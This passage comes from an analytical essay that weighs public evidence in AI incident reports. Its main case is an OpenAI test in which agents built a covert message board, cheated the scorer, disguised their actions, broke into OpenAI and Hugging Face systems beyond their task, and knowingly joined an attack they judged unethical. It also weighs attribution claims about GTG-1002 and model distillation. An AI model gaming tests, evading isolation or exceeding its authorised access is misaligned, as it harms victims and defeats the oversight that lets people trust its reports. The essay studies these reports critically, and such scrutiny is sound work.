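Even so, the two companies' timelines don't match everywhere. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that, according to Hugging Face's timeline, the agents first ran a command with full administrator rights on an outside computer at 04:01 UTC on 9 July. OpenAI's report puts the first confirmed access of that kind at 11:34, on a computer run by a customer of the cloud company Modal. If both mean the same computer, the timelines disagree by about seven and a half hours. The companies may have had different logs,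 or counted different things as full access. The gap would matter in an argument about how soon somebody should have noticed the access, but not in one about who did it.

The accounts agree more closely about the end of the incident. Hugging Face says it cut off the agents on 13 July, and Wijk and colleagues found that the agents' transcripts showed them losing access then.

The timeline makes it unlikely that OpenAI knew much earlier than 20 July and said nothing. OpenAI writes that it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. (*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists this under 16 July.) Hugging Face could easily contradict this if it were untrue. OpenAI also left the test running until 19 July, while agents were breaking into more of its own systems. If it had known what was happening,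 it would have had strong reason to stop the test.

### Who disclosed first, and how long it took

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion first because it was the victim and had to warn its users, whom it advised to replace their access tokens. It wrote that commercial models had refused to analyse the attack logs, so it had used an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run. This account suits a company whose platform hosts such models, but that is not a good reason to doubt that the intrusion happened, because a platform gains little by inventing a break-in to its own systems.

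OpenAI admitted its role five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes, and only a day after making the connection. But OpenAI probably could not have kept its role secret for long, because Hugging Face already had the name of OpenAI's server in its records and law enforcement had a report of the attack. OpenAI's quick admission in July is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle an incident that nobody else could see.

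OpenAI has since described several such incidents, which the table compares with the intrusion itself. Each delay runs from when the company noticed the incident to the earliest public account we can identify from the reports and from Willison's post of 7 August about OpenAI's talk at Black Hat, a security conference. Some of the true delays may be shorter, because earlier public accounts may exist.

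| Events | Who noticed, and when | Who disclosed, and the delay | Evidence released | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May: agents leave each other messages and reach the internet without permission | An OpenAI team, late May | OpenAI, by 7 August; about ten weeks | Dates and a few quoted messages | Outside METR's scope |
| 26 June to 4 July: agents gain administrator control of an internal OpenAI service | OpenAI, after alerts on 27 June and 5 July | OpenAI, by 26 August; up to 60 days | Dates and a technical description | The software's maker received the flaw on 6 July; METR discussed the events only briefly |
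| 9 to 13 July: the attack on Hugging Face | Hugging Face, by 13 July; OpenAI made the link on 20 July | Hugging Face after three days; OpenAI one day after making the link | Both companies' timelines, counts and quoted reasoning | METR and Redwood, on the agents' behaviour |
| 13 to 19 July: agents break further into OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI, 19 July | OpenAI, by 7 August; up to 19 days | Dates and a technical description | Outside METR's scope |

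OpenAI took longer to disclose the events that only it could see. This doesn't prove that it was hiding them, because companies don't usually announce every failure in an internal test, and the early events may have looked minor before July. But on 26 May agents had also used exposed credentials to create material on Hugging Face's platform. Hugging Face would probably have wanted to know about this, even though OpenAI says it has no evidence that it was connected to the July intrusion.

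OpenAI's technical report is unflattering about how the company handled the warnings. The alert on 27 June led responders to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an internal service as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the run. On 5 July another team found that agents had taken administrator control of the service. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing two days later. The report says that the message board's existence was "not apparent" to the leaders handling incidents at that time. Responders had identified it eight days earlier, so this statement can be true only if the information did not reach those leaders.

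Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which relied on OpenAI's own report, said that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI acknowledged in its report that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. A developer that admits this much is probably not leaving out every embarrassing fact. However, OpenAI says it is still reviewing how its staff handled the warnings, so its public account of that part is incomplete.

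### Records that OpenAI did not control

Hugging Face's logs are the most useful of these, but they are slightly less independent than they look. Hugging Face wrote in its July timeline that it had reconstructed about 17,600 actions from the agent's logs on a code sandbox, an isolated computer for running code. OpenAI did not control that record, but the attacker had made it.

This matters more than it would with an ordinary program, because these agents were inclined to falsify records. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they reviewed contained actions that an agent had deliberately disguised. All the cases were small and obvious tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automatic scorer, not human investigators. The reviewers looked for subtler tampering and found none, but they could not rule it out. Anyone investigating such an incident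 should therefore compare the agents' transcripts with records from machines that the agents could not change.

Other companies can confirm parts of a developer's account. Modal said the agents had not compromised its platform, only a customer's application running on it. Dubach reports that JFrog, which makes the software behind OpenAI's internal service, has described working with OpenAI on a previously unknown flaw. This supports OpenAI's claim that such a flaw existed, but JFrog could not confirm what the agents did at Hugging Face.

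OpenAI also says that the security company CrowdStrike helped validate its key findings. This adds little weight for now, because OpenAI describes CrowdStrike as one of the experts retained to assist its lawyers and reports the validation in its own words. Hugging Face also employed outside forensic specialists. In both cases, readers know that somebody competent looked at the evidence, but not what they concluded or whether they had reservations.

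A criminal investigation could produce better records, because investigators can often compel companies to hand over material. The Record reported in July that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, had said that the company strongly believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent". Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the US law against computer intrusion, and argued that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. The comparison is useful whatever one thinks of charges, because it is easy to accept an explanation of an accident more readily from a cooperative company than from a rival country.

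### How the accounts changed

Both companies made corrections, most of them reasonable. According to Dubach, Hugging Face revised its estimate of the attack's length to about four and a half days, including two and a half inside its own systems. On 30 July it corrected what it had said about the role of outside organisations. It also toned down its description of five customer datasets that the agents had read, and now says only that the datasets' names and files suggest a connection to test problems and solutions.

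OpenAI's most important correction concerned which model had led the attack. On 21 July, OpenAI called the model a "pre-release model". A week later, it said the model was an internal research prototype that it had never intended to release, and that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. The two descriptions have very different commercial consequences, because "pre-release" suggests that customers were about to get the model. OpenAI put the correction in a dated update and left the original wording below it, so readers can see both.

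The August report describes an incident that the July correction did not mention. On 19 July, agents running on another internal model regained administrator access to OpenAI's own service. That model came from the same family as Astra, which OpenAI was preparing to release, although OpenAI says it was a distinct model with different later training. The July correction was still accurate, because it was about Hugging Face, but a reader who concluded from it that nothing related to Astra had misbehaved would have been wrong. It is worth checking exactly which systems and dates such a reassurance covers.

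The technical report is also inconsistent about how much the agents took. Its main text refers to "limited internal data" and four private code repositories, while its list of key events describes "large-scale exfiltration" from Hugging Face's cloud systems. Hugging Face reported no bulk extraction from its databases, as far as it could tell from the machines it examined. These statements can all be true, since code, cloud storage and databases are different things and much of the material may have been code. But a reader who saw only one of them would be misled about the damage.

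### What METR and Redwood Research saw

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They had a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each with the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works). They also talked in some depth to nine OpenAI researchers.

The reviewers got much better evidence on their later visits. On the first two, they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion, so nobody could use them to estimate what share of the agents joined the attack. After the reviewers pointed out that their data was incomplete, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the message board, whether or not those agents had attacked anything.

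They also tested whether this larger set was complete by taking 100 messages from the board at random and looking for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in the set had produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. A sample of 100 can support that claim, but not a much stronger one. Even if they had traced all 100 messages to agents in the set, they could have said with 95% confidence only that those agents wrote at least 97% of the messages on the board (0.97¹⁰⁰ is about 0.05).

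Their counts were:

- about 1,200 agents that used the main message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another;
- over 70,000 messages and files on the board between 8 and 13 July;
- about 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the research prototype. The rest ran on a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer safeguards than the one OpenAI had already released to the public. These counts do not conflict with Hugging Face's 17,600 actions, because an agent can take many actions and most of the messages did not involve Hugging Face.

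### Where the accounts disagree about motive

OpenAI first said that the agents were trying to get test solutions from Hugging Face's database. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scorer worked. Many had already found the correct answer to their task by cheating. They wrongly assumed that the scorer would also check how they had got it, and they were looking for records at Hugging Face that would help them fool it.

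OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) still names looking up solutions online as a primary driver, but adds that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the correct answer. That fits the reviewers' explanation better, because an agent that already has the answer has little reason to steal it. The two motives also call for different remedies. Hiding the answers better would help against an agent that wants to steal them, but not much against one that wants to deceive the scorer.

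Hugging Face's records could not have settled this. They show which files the agents opened, but an agent might open a file from an earlier test run for either reason. In late July, Fortune (2026) wrote that the AI "didn’t know it was hacking" and was just completing a task. A Hugging Face employee who had worked on the company's timeline told the magazine that the agent "wasn’t trying to break things". The transcripts later made it hard to defend the claim that the AI didn't know it was hacking. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, and joined it anyway to help the other agents. OpenAI itself quotes an agent's reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized".

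A chain of thought may be an incomplete record of why a model acts, but it is still much better evidence of motive than a list of files.

### What the reviewers could not see

OpenAI chose the period the reviewers examined, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts were from 7 July or later. The reviewers' agreement with OpenAI covered seven questions about the agents' behaviour. It excluded the extent of the security breach, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of OpenAI's investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's technical report before it came out and did not check its claims. The two August reports therefore support each other where they overlap, mostly on what the agents did and said, but the outside review does not confirm the rest of OpenAI's report.

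The agreement also left out how the behaviour arose in training. METR had wanted independent investigators to examine this. According to The Decoder, its proposal included asking whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address the causes. METR acknowledged that a full investigation might take weeks or months. OpenAI has published its own explanation, with charts showing that cheating and unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the prototype. This explanation may well be right, but nobody outside the company has publicly confirmed it.

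The reviewers could not question the prototype, because OpenAI had shut it down and restricted access to it. They also could not search OpenAI's systems directly and had to ask the company for data. Most transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained enough control to alter the board. The reviewers thought it unlikely that agents had changed the copy in any important way, but they could not rule it out.

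A more unusual weakness was that the reviewers relied on AI for much of the analysis. They had more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many to read in six days, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It missed a large amount of data for one early chart, invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and described an agent's plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. The reviewers corrected the errors they found but expected that there were others, and they could not rule out that the model had misled them on purpose. Their main counts are probably less vulnerable to this than their descriptions of what the agents were thinking, because a count of messages is easier to check by other means.

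### What remains unpublished

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the outside report except the general terms of the review. The reviewers state that, except where they say so, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Their private report quoted over 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. The public does not have the full transcripts, the full message board, the details of how OpenAI trained the prototype, or the name of the service where agents stored files, which OpenAI calls "Organization 1".

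There are good reasons for some of this. The transcripts contain working attacks and probably other people's credentials, and a company whose service the agents misused may not want its name in the report. OpenAI said it withheld the training details and limited quotations to protect its intellectual property. That is plausible, but the training details would also show how far OpenAI's choices had caused the behaviour.

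One claim in OpenAI's report would be fairly easy to test. OpenAI says that if its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning had been running in July, it would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach. OpenAI also says it used what it learned from investigating the incident to improve its monitor's ability to catch this type of behaviour. If the current system includes those improvements, its success on the July transcripts is not surprising. A better test would be to run it on incidents its designers had not seen and to report how often it raised false alarms.

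### How often such incidents happen

A self-reported incident proves that something can happen, and a collection of them gives a minimum number of incidents but not a rate. The number of reports depends on how many incidents occur, how many the developer notices and how many of those it discloses. Suppose one developer has 20 incidents in a year, notices four and discloses two, while another has five, notices four and discloses all four. The second appears twice as dangerous, although it had a quarter as many incidents.

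OpenAI's investigation of the July intrusion found that agents had first written a file to its internal service on 20 April, and that agents had used a few outside accounts during other tests. OpenAI might never have connected these events if Hugging Face had not caught the intruder. A developer that starts looking harder for incidents will probably report more of them, even if its models behave no worse than before.

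Even within this one incident, the share of agents that joined the attack depends on which agents one counts. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on the test, so the 700 that joined were at most about 3.5% of the total. Those 700 were about 58% of the agents that used the message board. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly joined. All of these figures are accurate, so someone could minimise or exaggerate the danger by choosing which one to quote.

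The hundreds of agents also can't be counted as independent observations, because they were reading one another's messages. A standard formula estimates the equivalent number of independent observations as n / (1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of observations and r is the correlation between any two of them. With a correlation of 0.1, 533 agents provide about as much information as ten independent agents, and with a correlation of 0.5, about as much as two. Nobody has measured the correlation here, but it was probably high, because the agents were giving each other instructions.

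The conditions were also unusual. The agents had reduced safeguards and very large amounts of computing power, and many had tasks they could not solve. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. Each of these tasks was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as each of the other 700. Dubach rightly says that one such test is not an estimate of how often agents will do this. But Wijk and colleagues note reports of similar improvised message boards among other companies' agents, so the behaviour is probably not limited to OpenAI's agents.

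To estimate a rate, outsiders would need to know how many comparable runs a developer had made, what share of them it had monitored, and how many had gone wrong in minor ways. If a developer made 300 independent runs, monitored all of them well and found no incidents, outsiders could still say with 95% confidence that the true rate was below about 1%. Without these figures, "no known incidents" could mean that the agents behaved well or that nobody was looking. A law requiring developers to report incidents would help only with the incidents they noticed.

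## Testing an accusation against an outside attacker or rival

OpenAI had little to gain by falsely blaming its own models for the intrusion at Hugging Face. Someone who accuses an outsider often does have something to gain, and also has to prove who was responsible (security specialists call this attribution).

Attackers usually work through rented servers, stolen accounts and other people's computers, so a log can show where a request came from without showing who sent it. Investigators try to identify the sender from clues such as a server used in an earlier attack, a shared payment card or a mistake by the attacker. Accusers are often least willing to publish their best clues. If a developer reveals which detail gave an account away, the next attacker will change that detail. An intelligence agency may know who was responsible because it was already reading the attacker's messages, and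 it would lose that access if it revealed how it knew.

### What a public accusation should contain

When investigators publish a report on an intrusion, they usually include indicators of compromise, such as the attacker's tools or the addresses of its computers. As the University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains, anyone who finds the same traces on their own network can infer that they were a victim of the same campaign. Outsiders can therefore use indicators to check that an attack happened and how it was carried out. Indicators are much less useful for identifying the attacker, unless someone has already tied those tools or addresses to a known group.

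Scholars of attribution want accusers to publish more evidence. In *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, Rid and Buchanan (2015) separate the technical question of how an attack worked from the questions of who was responsible and why, and argue that publishing more detail makes an accusation more credible. In *The Law and Politics of Cyberattack Attribution*, Eichensehr (2020) proposes that international law should require a state that publicly accuses another to give enough evidence for others to cross-check the accusation.

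An accuser should also state how confident it is and which alternatives it considered. A 2018 guide by the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence reserves "high confidence" for cases where the evidence leaves no reasonable alternative. Companies also use the phrase, but they are not required to follow that definition.

### The Sony precedent

In November 2014 attackers disabled computers at the film studio Sony Pictures and published its emails, shortly before the studio was due to release a comedy about killing North Korea's leader. On 19 December the FBI blamed the North Korean government. It said that the malware resembled earlier North Korean malware, that the attack shared infrastructure with other North Korean activity, and that the tools resembled those used in a 2013 attack on South Korean banks and media. It added that it could not share everything because it had to protect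 its sources and methods.

Many security specialists, including Bruce Schneier, found this unconvincing because attackers copy one another's code and use the same hijacked servers. Some suspected a former employee instead. In January 2015 the FBI's director said that the attackers had sometimes failed to hide internet addresses that only North Korea used. The New York Times then reported that the NSA had been inside North Korean networks since before the attack. In 2018 the Justice Department charged a North Korean programmer, who has never stood trial, and released a long affidavit tracing the email and social media accounts behind the attack.

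The doubters were right that the evidence published in December 2014 was thin, and the FBI was probably right about North Korea. A reader who sees only weak public evidence cannot tell whether the secret evidence is stronger. But the affidavit shows that the government could eventually publish a good deal of account evidence, so protecting "sources and methods" is a better reason for delaying publication than for withholding evidence permanently.

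### Anthropic's report on GTG-1002

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) accuses a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company named GTG-1002, of using Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, to attack roughly 30 organisations. They included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic wrote that it detected the group in mid-September 2025, and that over ten days it banned the accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It validated a "handful" of successful intrusions and said that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

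Anthropic said only that the group had targeted about 30 organisations, but some news reports claimed more. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* began by saying that the group had used Claude to breach at least 30. AFP's *Anthropic says Chinese state hackers deployed AI for autonomous attacks* (2025) said the group had stolen data from about 30.

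Anthropic did not name any victims, publish any indicators or explain why it blamed China. In the Sony case, anyone could see that an attack had happened because the stolen emails were online. For GTG-1002, the public has only Anthropic's word that an attack happened. A transcript in which Claude reports a successful break-in is also weak evidence of one, because Anthropic reports that Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work. Anthropic says it validated the successes but does not explain how.

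#### The grounds for blaming China

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, gave CyberScoop some of the grounds for the accusation. He said the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups, and its targets fitted the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security. Its operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to be inactive during a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was other evidence that he could not share.

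The working hours are weak evidence, because several other countries share China's time zone and private firms keep office hours too. The holiday is slightly better evidence. If it lasted one day and the group was idle on one weekday in five anyway, a quiet holiday would be at most five times as probable for a Chinese office as for anyone else, a likelihood ratio of at most 5. A group that wanted to look Chinese could also take the day off.

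The overlap with earlier groups could be much stronger evidence. Other security companies keep their own records of those groups, so they could have checked the overlap if Anthropic had named the group and the infrastructure.

Anthropic's report discussed no other suspects. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that it was odd for Chinese state hackers to use an American company's model, where they were likely to be caught, when they had private models. She suggested that they wanted to be seen, to send a message to Washington. That is possible, but the same explanation would fit almost any careless attack. Anthropic's later reports of heavy use of Claude from China make the choice of model look less odd, although those reports also rest on Anthropic's own records.

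#### The attack speed and the 80 to 90% figure

The day after publication, Anthropic corrected its online summary of the report to say that the AI made "thousands of requests, often multiple per second", rather than "thousands of requests per second". If the new wording means a few requests per second, the original figure was about a thousand times too high.

The error matters because Anthropic had used the speed of the attack as proof that the AI was working autonomously. A few requests per second is still too fast for a person typing each one, but a program written by people could decide what to ask and call Claude repeatedly at that rate. Klein described such a program to CyberScoop and said building it was the hardest part of the operation and took intensive human work.

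The 80 to 90% figure is hard to interpret because Anthropic did not say what it had counted. In one of its examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. Measured by time, Claude's share in these examples is between 86% and 99%, but this measure leaves out the work of building the program and treats an hour of a model's time as equal to an hour of a person's.

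#### The missing indicators

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report had no indicators of compromise and that the techniques it described were "all off-the-shelf things which have existing detections". The Stack quoted a consultant who scored it "90% Flex 10% Value". BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical information and got no answer, according to a copy of its article in the AI Incident Database. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), credited Anthropic with disclosing the attack but wrote that defenders still did not know which tasks AI had really accelerated or how often people had to intervene.

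Klein answered that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others with which it had agreements. He said it was "just not something that we wanted to share with the general public", and he gave no reason in the interview. Anthropic could plausibly have worried that publishing the indicators would reveal how it spots such accounts or identify a victim. But it did publish an outline of how the group got past Claude's safeguards, which seems more useful to an imitator than the address of an abandoned server.

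Anthropic also stood to gain from the story. *Spotting cybercrime is working for Anthropic's marketing* (Jones, 2025), by a Semafor reporter, argued that disclosing the attack was good advertising, and Anthropic's report does recommend Claude for cyber defence. But even the harshest of these critics mostly attacked the report's usefulness and its claims about AI, and did not say that Anthropic had invented the campaign.

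#### China's response and later corroboration

China's embassy in Washington denied involvement, according to the BBC. A bare denial is almost no evidence either way here, since a government would issue one whether or not it was responsible.

No victim or government agency appears to have publicly confirmed the attack since. MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of known attack methods, attributes the campaign to a "likely China nexus" actor, which is weaker wording than Anthropic's. The entry is based on published reports, so it is not a second source. The firms that received the indicators have not publicly contradicted Anthropic, but their agreements may prevent them from discussing it.

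In September 2026, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) called the same operation a "suspected state-sponsored campaign". The wording may just be loose, but it is more cautious than the flat statement in 2025. Anthropic added that sophistication had "stopped being a reliable signal" of who is behind an operation. In 2025 it had stressed that GTG-1002 was well resourced and professionally coordinated, so that description is now weaker evidence that a state was involved.

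The 2026 report also contains an accusation that is easier to check. Anthropic attributed another operation to a Russian group, listed indicators, and noted that public reporting linked that group to Midnight Blizzard, which security companies already track. It also noted that Microsoft had described one of the group's methods two months earlier. Outsiders can compare those accounts, which they still cannot do for GTG-1002.

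### The distillation accusations

American developers have also accused Chinese competitors of covertly distilling their models through masses of fake accounts. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger one, and developers routinely do it with their own models. Anthropic complained in February 2026 that the covert distillation broke its terms of service and its ban on use from China. Breaking those rules is not obviously theft, and Fortune (2026) described a dispute over where theft ends and standard industry practice begins.

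OpenAI said in January 2025 that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, may have used its data without permission. In February 2026, according to Just Security, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and systematically collected its models' answers. A White House memo in April warned foreign entities about such campaigns, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft*.

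Anthropic has published the most figures. They come from its February post, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026), its September report, and a June letter to two senators, which Music Business Worldwide describes in *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. An exchange is one request and Claude's answer.

| Published in 2026 | Accused | Exchanges, at least | Period |
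|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | 150,000 | Not given |
| February | Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | Not given |
| February | MiniMax | 13 million | Not given |
| June | Alibaba | 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June |
| September | Alibaba | 151 million | May to July |
| September | Moonshot AI | 23 million | May to July |
| September | DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| September | Zhipu (Z.ai) | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
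| September | Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The two figures for Alibaba are hard to reconcile. The June figure averages 640,000 exchanges a day. Even if all the exchanges in that figure took place in May and early June, at least 122 million more must have followed in the 56 days to the end of July, or about 2.2 million a day. Either Alibaba more than tripled its rate after Anthropic reported it to the Senate, or Anthropic later attributed to Alibaba some traffic it had not counted in June, but Anthropic does not say which.

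Such a count also depends on how Anthropic sorted the traffic. The laboratories mostly used proxy services, which resell access to many customers. Anthropic wrote in February that one such service mixed distillation with unrelated requests. Anthropic also found that some of the accounts Alibaba used carried traffic for DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

#### Who was behind the accounts

In February Anthropic said it had attributed each campaign with high confidence, using internet addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, corroboration from unnamed industry partners. It said it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, matched data from Moonshot's accounts to the public profiles of senior staff, and compared the timing of MiniMax's campaign with the company's published product plans. These details are more specific than anything Klein said about GTG-1002. If accurate,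 they are strong evidence, because an unrelated customer would be very unlikely to send requests carrying traces of a senior Moonshot employee.

Anthropic wrote that it published the post to "make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome". The post contains conclusions, totals and one approximate prompt, but no logs, account data or names. Anthropic has good reasons to withhold some of this, because the records would show the laboratories which traces to remove and might identify other customers. It could have shown redacted records to an outside reviewer, but has not said that it did.

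#### From collecting answers to copying a model

Evidence that a laboratory collected millions of answers does not show how much they improved its models. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude's answers to train three versions of its Qwen model. Anthropic could plausibly know this because, by its account, the laboratories also used Claude to build and run their training systems, so some of that work would have passed through its own service. Anthropic also wrote in February that the laboratories' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on American models. Establishing that would require training comparable models with and without the copied answers, and outsiders have neither the answers nor the training data.

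Anthropic has an interest in the stronger claim. It supports export controls on advanced chips, and if Chinese laboratories can catch up without those chips, the controls look pointless. In its June letter it asked Congress to close gaps in the controls and to penalise laboratories that distil American models.

#### Denials and silence

China's Commerce Ministry said the US government's accusations had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, the state-run Global Times quoted Tian Feng as saying that Chinese companies had advanced by using lawful data and that Anthropic had itself misused training data. Tian used to run a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic added to its list of offenders in September. Anthropic did agree in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to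 settle a lawsuit by authors over its use of their books, but this has no bearing on what Alibaba did.

The accused companies have said less. Alibaba had not responded when the Global Times went to press in June. In September Anthropic alleged that Moonshot had secretly sent nearly 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and presented Claude's answers to those customers as its own. Moonshot declined to comment, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond to requests for comment sent outside business hours, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. An innocent company would have a strong commercial reason to deny this, so Moonshot's refusal to comment counts somewhat against it, though it may have been following legal advice.

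#### Whether anyone has confirmed the accusations

The closest thing to outside confirmation is an advisory by three US agencies, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the agencies' warning signs, such as accounts that run around the clock. These signs would help a developer spot a new campaign, but readers can't use them to check who ran the earlier ones.

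It is unclear how independent the advisory is, because Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities. But the six companies named in the agencies' summary include StepFun, which is not among the seven laboratories in Anthropic's September report, and leave out Xiaomi and SenseTime, which are. So the agencies were probably not just repeating Anthropic, though they may have relied on other American developers with the same interests.

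According to The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов*, the White House made the more specific accusation that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop its Kimi K3. Anthropic's September report does not support this. Its account of Moonshot concerns other Claude models, and it names Zhipu as the laboratory that targeted Fable and then gave up. The White House may have had other evidence, as with the suspicion that a China-linked group had used the jailbreak of Fable 5.

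Better confirmation may come from China. NDTV Profit's *China Probes AI Startups DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Claude Data Routing, Breaches*, citing The Information, reports that Chinese authorities have opened investigations into the two companies over the alleged passing of customers' requests to Claude. An investigation is not a finding. But a finding against either company would be very strong evidence, because Beijing has every reason not to prove an American accuser right. (The same article says that DeepSeek rerouted 12.1 million exchanges. Anthropic gives that number for all of DeepSeek's distillation and does not say how many were customers' requests.)

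A Moonshot customer who had saved a question and Kimi's answer from those ten days could also check the accusation by asking Anthropic to look for the same text in its logs. A long answer that matched word for word would be almost impossible to explain unless Moonshot had sent the request to Claude.

### Grading the two cases

The grades below are judgements about the public evidence. "Confirmed" would mean that outsiders can check the evidence themselves. "Probable" means that the accuser describes specific records or that several informed parties agree. "Possible" means that the stated grounds also fit other explanations, and "unsupported" means that nobody has published any grounds.

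| Question | GTG-1002 | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Did the event happen? | Probable | Probable |
| Was the method as described? | Probable that Claude automated much of the work; possible that it did 80 to 90% | Probable that laboratories collected answers for training; possible that this explains much of their progress |
| Was it the accused? | Possible | Probable for the five companies that both Anthropic and the agencies name; possible for the others |
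| Did a state direct it? | Possible | Unsupported |

The event gets the same grade in both columns, but the evidence for it is stronger in the distillation case, because several developers and agencies report mass querying, while only Anthropic has described GTG-1002 from its own records. The claim of state direction is the weakest part of both cases. For GTG-1002, it depends on the choice of targets and on an overlap with groups that Anthropic has not named. In the distillation case, the agencies allege only that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", and a government can know what a company is doing without having ordered it.

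## Weighing denials and forged counter-evidence

China's embassy answered Anthropic's accusation about GTG-1002 with a bare denial, which gives readers almost no information. A denial that comes with documents is harder to weigh. Suppose a developer accuses a rival of copying its model through fake accounts, and keeps the account records secret so that the rival can't learn which traces exposed it. The rival then publishes what it says are its own network logs, which show no traffic to the developer on the dates in question. If the rival forged the logs, the developer may know at once, because they contradict its records. But to prove the forgery to anyone else, the developer would have to publish the records it was trying to protect.

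The developer can say that the logs are fake, but it could say the same about genuine logs, and outsiders couldn't tell the difference. Secrecy can therefore help a false accuser as well as hurt an honest one. But a forger can't see the secret record and has to guess what it contains, and anyone who compares the forgery with the record will notice a wrong guess. This helps the accuser only if someone else has seen both.

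### Four kinds of counter-evidence

People use the word "fake" for several different things, and an accuser needs a different answer to each.

| What someone does | Example | What can refute it while the accuser's record stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| Invents a document, image or log | The "whistleblower" papers of January 2026 | Signs of how the forger made it; people who know what real ones look like |
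| Alters a genuine record | Russian satellite images after the loss of Flight MH17 | Another party's record of the same place and time |
| Misrepresents a real expert | Chinese reports on the hacking group Volt Typhoon | The expert, and the original text |
| Calls real evidence fake, without offering any of their own | Politicians who dismiss a true story as misinformation | Often nothing, unless someone trusted can authenticate the evidence |

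A forger can also mix invented and genuine material. Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit* reports that Russian military intelligence did this in 2017 with emails from Emmanuel Macron's presidential campaign, and that the authentic emails made the false ones more convincing.

### What a clearing document is worth

Suppose 80% of innocent parties could produce a document that clears them, and 5% of guilty parties would forge one. The likelihood ratio is then 16 (0.80 / 0.05), so a reader who started at even odds should think a party that produces such a document is 94% likely to be innocent (16/17). If 40% of guilty parties would forge one, the ratio is only 2 and the probability of innocence is 67%.

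| Chance that a guilty party forges a document | Likelihood ratio | Probability of innocence if a document appears | Probability of innocence if none appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16 | 94% | 17% |
| 40% | 2 | 67% | 25% |
| 80% | 1 | 50% | 50% |

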